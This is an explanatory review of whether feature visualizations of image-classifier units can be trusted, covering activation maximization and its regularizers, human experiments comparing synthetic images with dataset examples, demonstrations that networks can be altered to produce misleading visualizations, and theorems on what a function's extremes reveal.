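# Can feature visualizations be trusted? The evidence on their reliability

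## How feature visualization works and what it was said to show

Feature visualization is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one small part of a network, and a program searches for the image that makes that part respond most strongly. The resulting synthetic picture is often dreamlike, with recognizable fragments such as fur, wheels or eyes. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, use these pictures as evidence of what the parts of a network detect.

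If the search produces a picture of a dog's eye, that part of the network may detect dogs' eyes. But it could also respond to any dark, glossy disc, or to both eyes and car headlights, and the eye could even be a by-product of the search settings. Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from such a picture.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "gorilla" or "bell pepper". It computes these scores through layers of units. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the outputs of the previous layer, using weights set during training. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't trust your eyes* that "unit" can mean a single neuron or a whole channel, which is a set of neurons that apply the same small filter at every position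 in the image. The classifier usually tested is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which was trained on labeled photographs from the ImageNet collection.

### The search

The general method, activation maximization, goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They reasoned that the pattern that excites a unit most "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". One way to find such a pattern is to look through a dataset, but they saw no need to stop there. If f(x) is the unit's activation when the network receives image x, the task is to find

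x* = arg max f(x)

where "arg max" means the input at which f is largest. The function has many peaks and no formula gives the highest one, so the program climbs:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and read off the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how much the activation would rise if that value rose slightly.
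4. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising, or for a fixed number of steps.

Steps 3 and 4 make up the update rule

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η · ∂f(xₜ)/∂xₜ

in which η is the step size. Training a network relies on much the same calculus, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, explain in their survey, except that training changes the weights, while here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The recipe has lasted: *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives it in nearly the words of 2009.

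Erhan's group tried the method on small networks that had learned from handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and from patches of natural photographs (12 by 12). They started the search from nine different noise images, and to their surprise most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's pattern back into the network and found that it activated mainly that unit. Both results supported treating the pattern as an accurate picture of what the unit responds to. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, though, the runs no longer converged on a single maximum, and the group thought it "perhaps unrealistic" to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images grew. Six years later, researchers were applying the method to networks with inputs of 227 by 227 pixels.

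An image that strongly activates a unit also may not show anything distinctive about that unit. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image that maximizes the output for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" output too, sometimes more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike.

### Noise, and the constraints that remove it

On large networks, the plain search produces images that reach very high activations but look like static. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune show an image that a classifier labels "bell pepper" but in which no person would see a pepper. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) describe these results as a collection of "hacks": extreme pixel values, fine repeating patterns, and copies of a motif with no overall structure. These images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small,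 deliberate changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

Nobody has fully explained the static. Yosinski's group tentatively traced it to the first layer of their network, where filters for coarse edges had an average activation of about 90 and filters for the finest edges about 5. A later unit that takes input from both probably needs larger weights on the fine-edge filters. The gradient travels back through those weights, so it would favor fine detail. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the article that gave the method its standard form, partly attributes the static to operations that shrink the image between layers, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

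The remedy is regularization, a set of constraints that keep the search among images a person can read. In its simplest form it subtracts a penalty R(x) for unnatural images:

x* = arg max [ f(x) − R(x) ]

The penalty may be total variation, for instance, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels and so punishes static. Other constraints alter the image directly at each step, for example by blurring it slightly. Much of the method's history after 2009 is a history of such constraints, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert sorted them into three families:

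- **Frequency penalties** suppress fine detail. They also suppress real edges, which are fine detail too.
- **Transformation robustness** means that the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes can build up.
- **Learned priors** restrict the search to images that a second network, itself a model of real photographs, can produce. These give the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the prior.

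Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran their own optimization for 2,560 steps. At each step the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The program also adjusted the waves that make up the image, using decorrelated colors, rather than adjusting raw pixels. This made the pictures much better, but they could not tell whether it only sped up the optimization or also led it to different local maxima.

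The constraints affect what appears in the picture. Yosinski's group tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that they found complementary. These four gave visibly different pictures of the same "gorilla" unit. Some had fine texture and others broad shapes, and some filled the frame while others left only sparse outlines. Yosinski and colleagues advised looking at all four together, which is sensible but implies that no single picture fully represents the unit. A person who sees only one picture cannot tell which features come from the unit and which come from the settings.

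Newer work has mostly changed the constraints rather than settled this problem. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) fixes the strength of each wave in the image and lets the search change only the waves' positions, which keeps the result closer to natural images and makes the method usable on larger networks. *VITAL* (2025) replaces maximization with matching the statistics that real photographs produce inside the network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (May 2026) still lists as one of the method's problems that hand-designed regularization "may introduce external biases".

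### Why not simply look at photographs?

A much easier way to find out what strongly activates a unit is to run a large set of photographs through the network, sort them by the unit's activation, and look at the top of the list. These photographs are called the unit's dataset examples. Because they are real pictures, static and penalties are not a concern.

Real photographs contain many things at once, so it can be hard to tell which one a unit is responding to. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, where either the bird or the branch could be responsible. They add that the usual nine top images may all show one kind of thing even when the unit responds to several. For example, Yosinski's group found a channel that responded most strongly to dog faces, but also to flowers. Its top nine photographs contained no flowers, while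 the synthetic images partly showed them.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert based their argument for synthetic images on this weakness, writing that optimization "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations". They set dataset examples beside synthetic images for four units of InceptionV1. The captions, which Koop (2021) reproduces in the lecture slides *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, were "Baseball—or stripes?", "Animal faces—or snouts?", "Clouds—or fluffiness?" and "Buildings—or sky?" In each pair, the photographs suggest one answer and the synthetic image another. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, use the dog's eye to illustrate the claim before they test it. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs can hardly show which of the two a unit responds to,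 whereas a synthetic image that contains only an eye seems to settle the question.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that a visualization "establishes a causal link" because everything in the image is there to make the neuron fire more. This is true of the plain search, but the plain search yields static. The pictures people actually interpret come from a search with constraints, so some of what they show is there because it satisfied the constraints. Also, showing that certain pixels raise the activation within one peculiar synthetic image does not by itself show that the same pattern drives the unit in ordinary photographs.

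Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described a trade-off between the methods, which they placed on a single spectrum from unconstrained search to dataset examples. Weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but produce images very unlike the network's usual inputs, and strengthening the constraints makes the images more realistic but reintroduces the correlations. They also saw an advantage in dataset examples, because a dataset contains images that excite the unit weakly or moderately, while the search produces one extreme case.

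### Facets and polysemantic units

One extreme case can mislead even when it is genuine, and the 2017 article has an example much like the dog's eye. For unit 143 in the layer mixed4a, the ordinary search produced a picture with eyes and downward curves, which looked like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several images at once and added a "diversity term", which penalizes similarity between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but all of them showed fur. Dataset examples were broadly consistent with the unit responding to fur texture, and they included a spoon whose color and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate it.

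In this case the natural reading of the picture was wrong, and correcting it took more pictures and some photographs. But according to the article, pushing the images to differ can also introduce unrelated artifacts, such as eyes.

The article uses the word "facet" for one of the several appearances that can excite the same unit. For example, a unit in a later layer responded to many kinds of ball, and each kind was a facet. The 2019 survey reports that searches from different noise images often converge on similar pictures, so repeating the ordinary search is a poor way to find a unit's other facets. For the same reason, the agreement between Erhan's nine runs does not show that a unit responds to only one thing.

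The facets of balls share a common idea, but nobody has found one for unit 55 in the layer mixed4e. In 2017 its visualizations showed cats, foxes and cars, and the 2020 essay describes it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. They suspect that networks fit more features into a limited number of units by spreading features across many neurons, which they call superposition. A single picture of a cat's face would accurately show one thing unit 55 responds to, but would leave out the rest.

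One response is to run the search on a feature from a sparse autoencoder instead of on a raw unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to re-express a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *SALVE* (2025) does this for image classifiers. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) does it for diffusion models, which generate images, and compares the results with pictures of raw channels from the same layer. Both still depend on total-variation penalties and random transformations, so these constraints still influence the images even though the target is cleaner.

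The 2017 article called feature visualization "one of the most promising and developed research directions" but said that the method by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". It described the method as one building block among several tools.

### Three separate questions

Later critics challenged the stronger statements. Geirhos's group collected a list of them from the literature and concluded that the purpose of a visualization is to explain how networks process natural images. Most of the statements on the list are vaguer, describing what a network "detects" or "is looking for". The closest to the group's conclusion is the 2017 claim that the pictures let people see how GoogLeNet "builds up its understanding of images over many layers". Because the claims are vague, "Can the pictures be trusted?" combines three questions that require different evidence.

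Only experiments with people can show whether the picture helps a person predict what the unit will do, and Zimmermann and colleagues ran one. A perfectly faithful picture might still fail such a test because people cannot interpret it.

Geirhos and colleagues showed that feature visualizations can be faked. They altered networks so that the visualizations changed while the networks' responses to photographs stayed almost the same. This matters a great deal to an auditor who receives a network from a stranger, but it doesn't establish how often visualizations fail to match a network's responses when nobody has tampered with it.

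To find out whether a network processes a feature visualization the way it processes photographs, researchers have to measure whether a synthetic dog and a photographed dog activate the same units inside ordinary networks on the way to the same output. Even if they don't, a person could still look at the synthetic dog and guess correctly that the output unit stands for dogs.

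## Experiments that test whether the images help people

Researchers refined feature visualizations for more than a decade before anyone measured whether the images help people understand units inside a network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first such test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Each participant saw reference images for one unit of InceptionV1, with those that activate the unit very strongly on one side of the screen and those that activate it very weakly on the other. Between them were two query images, both photographs from ImageNet, one from each extreme of the unit's range. The participant had to pick the photograph that activates the unit strongly, so a guess would be right half the time.

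In some trials the reference images were synthetic, made with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. In others they were natural images from the dataset, which the team had meant as a simple baseline for the visualizations to beat. All ten participants worked with both kinds, and they did better with the natural images, choosing correctly in 92 ± 2 percent of trials, compared with 82 ± 4 percent for the synthetic ones. (The margins here and below are two standard errors.) They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images and felt certain more often. Without any reference images they were close to chance, so the synthetic images still gave them a good deal of information about the units.

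Borowski's group looked for conditions in which visualizations would help as much as photographs. Published visualizations are often hand-picked, but units chosen for their clarity gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference was not significant. In a further experiment with 23 people, lay participants and people familiar with this kind of network did not differ significantly. The experiment also varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73 percent for photographs and about 65 percent for visualizations. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it was 91 percent for photographs and 72 percent for visualizations, so the extra images helped mainly when they were photographs.

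Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that photographs may have an unfair advantage as references when the query images are photographs too. They reply that the point of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but the task doesn't test the main argument for synthetic images, which is that they isolate the cause of a unit's response. If the references show dogs' faces and one of the two query photographs contains a dog, the participant will choose correctly without needing to know whether the unit responds to the whole face or only to the eyes.

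### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested the causal argument directly. They reasoned that a person who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict what happens when the cause disappears. If a dog's eye drives the unit, covering the eye should lower the activation a lot, and covering the tail should barely change it.

They started from a photograph x that activates the unit strongly, and a program tried a square patch at every position p. The patch was 90 pixels wide, or 40 percent of the image's width, and had the average color of the pixels it covered. The program kept two of the resulting images xₚ:

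- the copy for which f(xₚ) is lowest, where the patch hides what the unit needs most
- the copy for which f(xₚ) is highest, where the patch hides something the unit can do without

The participant had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Both copies came from the same photograph, so the participant could no longer rely on a general resemblance to the references.

In the trial that the researchers used to explain the task, nine visualizations of a unit in a late layer contain fairly clear bird-like shapes. Next to them is a photograph of a bird, a dog and some water, and below it are two copies, one with a patch over the bird and one with a patch over the dog. The participant has to notice that the visualizations share something bird-like and choose the copy in which the bird is still visible. They click 1, 2 or 3 under that copy to record both their choice and their confidence. The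 instructions ask which image a machine would "favor" and don't mention activations. The researchers built this trial by hand to be easy, and real trials were often harder.

The experiment involved 323 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and two experts, the paper's two first authors. Each online participant saw only one kind of reference image, while the experts worked through all five. The main analysis used 50 online participants for each kind, all of whom had passed checks set in advance. The 18 units came from nine layers of InceptionV1, with one random unit from each of two parallel branches per layer.

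| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine feature visualizations | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Nine dataset examples | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Five dataset examples and four visualizations | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| Dataset examples, blurred except for the most important patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

The paper's abstract gives 68 percent for visualizations, but its results section and the project page give 67. Among the online participants, only the group without references differed significantly from the others.

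People got 60 percent right with no information about the unit at all, so 50 percent is the wrong yardstick here. A better one is the measure that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls explanation utility:

utility = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without explanation)

By this measure, the visualizations were worth 7 percentage points, and so were the photographs.

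Simple rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible was correct 63 percent of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose patch covers the less varied region, such as blue sky. When Zimmermann and colleagues took a majority vote of three of their own judgments about the main object, the object rule reached 70 ± 2 percent, slightly above what online participants achieved with visualizations. This may be because strongly activating photographs tend to have the relevant feature on or near the main object, which a person can find without an explanation of the unit.

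### How much the missing difference can prove

The occlusion experiment is weaker evidence against visualizations than it may seem. A rough calculation from the published margins puts the difference between visualizations and photographs at 0 ± 5 points, and the gain from having visualizations rather than no images at 7 ± 5. Visualizations could therefore be somewhat better or somewhat worse than photographs. The data do rule out the large advantage one would expect if synthetic images separated causes from correlations in a way that photographs cannot.

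The task may also have hidden some of the benefit. The patch has a fixed size and shape, so it can't cover just an eye without covering other parts of the face. A participant who understood that a unit responds to eyes might still see two copies that each hide part of the relevant area. Accuracy rose when the two copies differed more in how strongly they activated the unit, which suggests that some trials were hard because both copies activated it by similar amounts.

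Accuracy also varied greatly from unit to unit. For one unit, which seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, people could easily see the shared feature in both the references and the queries. For many others they were only a little above chance, and for one they were clearly below it. Researchers who choose units with clear visualizations may do better than these averages suggest. However, hand-picking units made little difference in the earlier experiment, though that had only ten participants. Random sampling is also the right way to judge how well the method works across a network, because an explanation of the whole network must include the units that are hard to read.

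Geirhos and colleagues later described both studies as favoring natural images. That is accurate for the task of choosing between two photographs, but in the occlusion task the online participants did equally well with either kind of reference. The experts scored 4 points higher with photographs, but there were only two of them, they had designed the experiment, and they saw the same query images several times.

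The difference between the two tasks probably has little to do with who took part. Before the occlusion experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the photograph-choice task online with 260 people, who scored 84 ± 3 percent with natural references and 65 ± 3 percent with synthetic ones. This gap was even larger than in the laboratory, so online participants can also do much better with photographs. A plausible explanation for the difference between the tasks is that photographs mainly help people match whole scenes, which is no use when both options show the same scene.

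Participants who saw visualizations also agreed with each other less than those who saw photographs, even though the two groups were equally accurate. The researchers measured how often two participants gave the same answer to the same trial, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.33 among people who saw photographs, 0.28 among people who saw no references, and 0.14 among people who saw visualizations. Visualizations therefore raised average accuracy but reduced agreement about individual images. The researchers suspect that people pick up on the same information in photographs because photographs are more familiar. This result is worrying for anyone who draws a conclusion from a published visualization, because another reader may well draw a different one.

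Synthetic images have the clearest advantage, in principle, when a unit responds strongly to something that appears in no available photograph. Dataset examples cannot reveal such a response, but a search over all possible images might. Neither task tests this situation, because all the query images and natural references came from ImageNet. Testing it would require a network with a known, unusual response, so that the researchers could check whether people had found it.

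### More networks and slightly harder questions

The settings of the visualization method had mostly been tuned for InceptionV1, a network from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the photograph-choice task to nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. They adjusted the number of optimization steps and the diversity term separately for each network to make the visualizations comparable. They made no visualizations for vision transformers, a newer type of network, because they could not justify a step in the only available procedure.

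Dataset examples helped people more than visualizations did for every network where the two could be compared. The best case for visualizations was a network trained to resist adversarial examples. Such networks should need less regularization, because an unconstrained search is less likely to produce static. Visualizations of this network were more useful than those of its ordinary counterpart, but dataset examples were still far more helpful.

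The first query images came from the very top and bottom of a unit's range. For two networks, the researchers then made the questions slightly harder by taking the images from around the 99th percentile, where the strong image still activates the unit more than about 99 percent of photographs do. Accuracy with dataset examples fell sharply, and accuracy with visualizations fell almost to chance. Visualizations had helped people recognize extreme responses, but people could hardly use them to predict responses that were merely strong. This is a more serious problem than doing worse than photographs, because most of what a unit contributes to a network happens below the extreme, and an explanation that holds only at the extreme covers a small part of the unit's behavior.

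The cost of such experiments led to an automated version. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program that compares images using DreamSim, a model of how similar two pictures look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query q and a set of reference images E. With q⁺ and q⁻ for the strongly and weakly activating queries, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the corresponding references, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

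p = σ( α · { [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)] } )

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α = 0.16 sets the scale to match human results. The probability p is high when the strong query looks more like the strong references than the weak query does. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

With dataset examples as references, the scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. The researchers used the scores to predict which units would be easiest and hardest in two networks, and 236 new participants did best on the predicted easy units and worst on the predicted hard ones. The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that better classifiers tended to have less interpretable units.

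A program that only compares how pictures look can therefore predict which units people will find easy. This supports the suspicion that the photograph-choice task largely measures visual matching. A high score shows that a unit's strongly activating images look alike, but it doesn't show that people understand what in those images the unit responds to.

### Human studies since 2025

Newer visualization methods may do better than the 2017 one. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 174 people did the occlusion task, either without visualizations or with visualizations from different methods, including the magnitude-constrained method of 2023. The type of visualization significantly affected how often they chose correctly. But all the units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a category such as "bell pepper", so a recognizable picture of the category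 may be enough to answer. The 2021 experiment tested units in the middle of the network, which are harder to name and are the ones researchers most need help with.

*VITAL* also concludes from a user study that its images are easier to understand than those of earlier methods. For a unit inside the network, the method matches statistics taken from the patches of real photographs most relevant to that unit. This may well make the picture more readable, but the picture also inherits whatever those photographs have in common. A better score for such a picture would therefore be weak evidence for the older claim that synthetic images reveal something dataset examples can't.

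Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the photograph-choice task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to, so participants should have scored 50 percent. Participants instead scored 60.0 percent for one network and 53.6 percent for another, apparently by ruling out the query that resembled the weakly activating references. Accuracy above 50 percent in this task therefore comes partly from elimination, and the size of the effect depends on the network.

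This makes the earlier comparisons between networks doubtful. Elimination may also explain some of the advantage of photographs, if weakly activating photographs are easier to interpret than weakly activating synthetic images. But it can't explain the whole advantage, because Borowski's participants did better with photographs even when they saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

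Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with tasks that participants couldn't solve by elimination. Participants either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought a feature was active, or described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis covered 377 people. Everyone saw a synthetic visualization, nine dataset examples and heatmaps of where the feature was active in those examples, so we can't tell from the results how much the visualization contributed. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People felt most confident about their descriptions of features from DINOv2, a widely used model, yet they located its features less accurately than those of any other model in the study.

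## Altered networks and proofs about what a maximum reveals

The visualizations gave participants in these experiments some information about the units tested, but the method doesn't guarantee this. The highest point of a function reveals little about its values elsewhere. For example, someone who knows only the position and height of a country's tallest mountain can't work out the altitude of a town 300 kilometers away.

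Geirhos and colleagues used this idea to alter networks so that they produce fake visualizations. They also used it to prove that, for most kinds of function, no rule can reliably reconstruct the function from its extremes.

### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data, which for an image classifier means photographs. The formula they give with this definition instead describes the reverse failure, in which two units behave differently but have the same visualization. The group produced both failures, and both matter to someone trying to interpret a visualization.

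Their first demonstration relies on the fact that visualizations look different from photographs at every stage of the search, from the initial noise to the finished picture. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with 99.49 percent accuracy, so a network can also respond differently to each. The group added units to InceptionV1 that make it do this and called them a fooling circuit. Visualizations of the last layer then showed whatever the group chose, such as the picture for a different category or the Mona Lisa.

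The altered network still classified photographs almost as well as the original. Its top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which its first choice is the right category, fell from 69.146 to 68.744 percent. Overall accuracy can stay similar even when individual predictions change, so the group also compared the two networks' predictions one by one on two other sets of photographs. The predictions matched on 99.52 percent of a newer set with the same categories and on 98.62 percent of a set showing only objects outside those categories.

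The group also proved that if photographs never overlap with the images the search passes through, there is a network that matches one unit on every photograph and a different unit on every image in the search. The result therefore doesn't depend on anything peculiar to InceptionV1.

The second demonstration relies on differences in activation strength instead of appearance. Visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so a network can contain silent units, which stay at zero for every training image but become active during the search for a visualization. With silent units added to one layer of ResNet-50, another common image classifier, all 512 units in the layer had nearly identical visualizations, even though each still responded to photographs in its own way. The network's accuracy didn't change.

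The group repeated the silent-unit demonstration on a network trained to resist adversarial examples and again got near-identical pictures, although accuracy fell slightly, from 63.924 to 63.784 percent. Such networks might seem safer because photographs and visualizations activate their units to more similar degrees.

*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) showed that retraining can also replace a unit's visualization without adding parts to the network. The photographs that most activated the altered unit still showed what it responded to, so dataset examples are a useful check. They are not a secure one, because Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, changed both the visualizations and the most activating dataset examples at once, with less than a 1 percent loss of accuracy.

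One objection is that altering a network this way requires someone who controls it and wants to deceive, while most researchers who use feature visualization study networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such deception "may rarely be plausible" and present the altered networks mainly as a proof of concept.

They also think the demonstrations matter for third-party audits, arguing that an interpretability method shouldn't depend on the good intentions of whoever built the model. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had proposed in 2019 that feature visualization should become part of testing AI applications. A company could then hide some behavior from a regulator by altering the model so that the pictures looked harmless. This is a strong reply where audits are concerned, because an audit needs to work on dishonest companies too.

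The fooling circuit changes the visualization of the unit it feeds, but the original unit stays in the network with its visualization unchanged, so an auditor who examined every unit might find it. Geirhos and colleagues also concede that a known trick is easy to detect, but they expect a contest like the one over adversarial examples, in which each defense led to a revised attack. Changing the visualization settings may not be enough to expose the circuit. When the group switched off all the random shifts, rotations and rescalings, the pictures changed substantially, but the classifier inside the fooling circuit recognized them just as accurately.

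### What the theorems prove

The altered networks show that a visualization can mislead. The theorems concern the broader question of what anyone could conclude about an unknown function from a perfect visualization of it.

Let f be a function that takes an image x and returns an activation between 0 and 1. Each pixel value also lies between 0 and 1. Geirhos and colleagues define the visualization of f as four pieces of information:

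Φ(f) = (xₘᵢₙ, xₘₐₓ, fₘᵢₙ, fₘₐₓ)

These are the images with the lowest and highest activations, and the two activation values. In practice, viewers often have less information, because a search may stop at a local peak and published pictures often appear without their activation values.

A decoder D is any rule that takes these four pieces of information and predicts f(x) for every possible image. It could be a formula, another neural network or a person looking at the pictures, and the theorems hold however sophisticated it is. Its error is the gap between the prediction and f(x) at the image where that gap is largest.

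One decoder is always available. It ignores the images and predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation every time. Proposition 1 is the simple observation that this guess can't be wrong by more than half the range:

largest error ≤ (fₘₐₓ − fₘᵢₙ) / 2

Theorem 1 is that no decoder can guarantee anything better, even if the user knows that f is a neural network. For every decoder and every f, there is another neural network f′ with exactly the same visualization for which

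largest error ≥ (f′ₘₐₓ − f′ₘᵢₙ) / 2

In the worst case, then, the two images add nothing to the two numbers.

An example with a single input between 0 and 1 shows why. Suppose the visualization gives a minimum of 0 at x = 0.2 and a maximum of 1 at x = 0.8. At least two functions fit:

- f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then climbs in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.8 and stays there.
- f₂ stays at 0 until x = 0.2, then climbs in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there.

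| x | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The decoder receives the same four numbers for both functions, so it must make the same prediction for both. At x = 0.5, one function equals 0 and the other equals 1. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by one half for both functions, and any other prediction is wrong by more than one half for one of them.

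Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, in which the decoder only has to decide whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same example shows that a correct answer still can't be guaranteed. At x = 0.5, one function is at its minimum and the other at its maximum, so either answer is wrong for one of them.

The functions in this example have flat stretches, so their extreme points aren't unique. The function f₁ is at its minimum everywhere from 0 to 0.5, so a search could return 0.1 as easily as 0.2. The two functions share a visualization only if the search returns 0.2 and 0.8 for both. Tilting the flat stretches very slightly fixes this technical weakness by making 0.2 and 0.8 the only extremes. The gap at 0.5 is then a little less than 1, and the error that no decoder can avoid is just under one half, so the argument still holds.

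Measuring the average error instead of the largest wouldn't help the decoder much either. One function could be close to 0 almost everywhere, with a narrow spike at 0.8, and another close to 1 almost everywhere, with a narrow dip at 0.2. They would have the same visualization but disagree at nearly every point.

### How much a user would need to know

A user who knows more about f can rule out some candidates. Geirhos and colleagues examined ten kinds of function to find out how much knowledge is enough. An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and a piecewise affine function consists of several such pieces. A monotonic function never switches between rising and falling, and a convex function curves upward like a bowl.

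| What the user knows about f | Predicting the value | Closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that f is a neural network, piecewise affine or monotonic | No guarantee better than the midpoint | No guarantee |
| f is convex | Errors of a quarter of the range remain possible | No guarantee |
| f has a known limit on its steepness | No guarantee better than the midpoint, unless the limit is strict | Only if the limit is strict |
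| f is affine with two or more inputs | Exact in some cases, no better than the midpoint in others | Only in some cases |
| f is affine with one input, or constant | Exact | Yes |

Without further conditions, only trivial functions can be fully determined from their minimum and maximum. An affine function with one input is an example, because two points determine a straight line. Image classifiers are far more complex.

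Two inputs are already enough to cause trouble. Imagine an image with just two pixels, and a unit that is most active when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark, and least active in the opposite case. The unit's activation could be

f(x₁, x₂) = a · x₁ + (1 − a) · (1 − x₂)

for any a between 0 and 1. If a is 0.99, the unit responds almost entirely to the brightness of the first pixel. If a is 0.01, it responds almost entirely to the darkness of the second. The extremes are the same in both cases, and here they are unique. When both pixels are bright, the activation equals a, which could be almost anything. This is the dog's-eye problem in miniature: the best image contains everything that raises the activation, however slightly, and doesn't reveal which parts matter most.

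A limit on steepness helps because it restricts what f can do between the extremes. In the one-input example, f₁ and f₂ both climb at a rate of about 3.3, so a user who knew that f never climbs faster than 2 could rule out both. If the limit were about 1.7, only a straight line could get from 0 to 1 in the available distance, and the user would know every value between the extremes. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples tend to change more gradually, which fits Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's finding that visualizations of such a network helped people more. But the silent-unit demonstration worked on a network of this kind, so ordinary robustness training evidently doesn't impose a strict enough limit.

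### How far the theorems reach

The theorems concern the worst case, so even a method that failed on only one unit in a million would have no guarantee. They prove that misleading functions exist but don't estimate how often training produces one.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple, with a slope between two flat stretches, so training could plausibly produce something similar. They add that each counterexample belongs to a large family. They concede that the training data may make such functions more or less likely, and they leave the average case open because solving it would require a detailed theory of what networks learn from realistic data.

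One row of the results covers neural networks trained on data, but it is less relevant to practice than it sounds. The proof allows any training data, including data invented to make the network learn f₁ or f₂, and doesn't rely on any properties of photographs. The theorems also require the decoder to predict the activation for every possible grid of pixels, and nearly all such grids look like random noise. A decoder could fail that requirement and still be right about every photograph.

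The definition of a visualization also leaves out the constraints that researchers put on the search. These constraints can add information as well as artifacts. In the two-pixel example, if the search could use any pixel values but were penalized for large ones, it would make the first pixel bright in proportion to a and the second dark in proportion to 1 − a, so the picture would reveal the weights. Geirhos and colleagues mention this possibility for affine functions. For more complicated functions, they expect their results to carry over to most variations of the method, including sets of dataset examples, because several peaks still don't determine the values between them. The theorems are therefore no reason to prefer dataset examples to visualizations.

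### Why people still score above chance

Geirhos and colleagues argue that Theorem 2 is compatible with the experiments in which people used visualizations to pick the more strongly activating photograph. A person is one decoder, and a decoder can work for some functions. The theorem implies only that for every function a person interprets correctly, there is another with the same visualization that they interpret wrongly. Geirhos and colleagues add that a person currently has no way to know in advance which of the two they are looking at. The experiments were also easier than the task in the theorem, because their photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range.

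This resolves the contradiction, but the experiments still provide evidence about trained units, because many of the units tested came from a random sample of a real network. If training produced misleading functions as often as harmless ones, people would have scored about 50 percent on average. They did better, so trained units are easier for people to interpret than they could be in the worst case, at least for extreme photographs.

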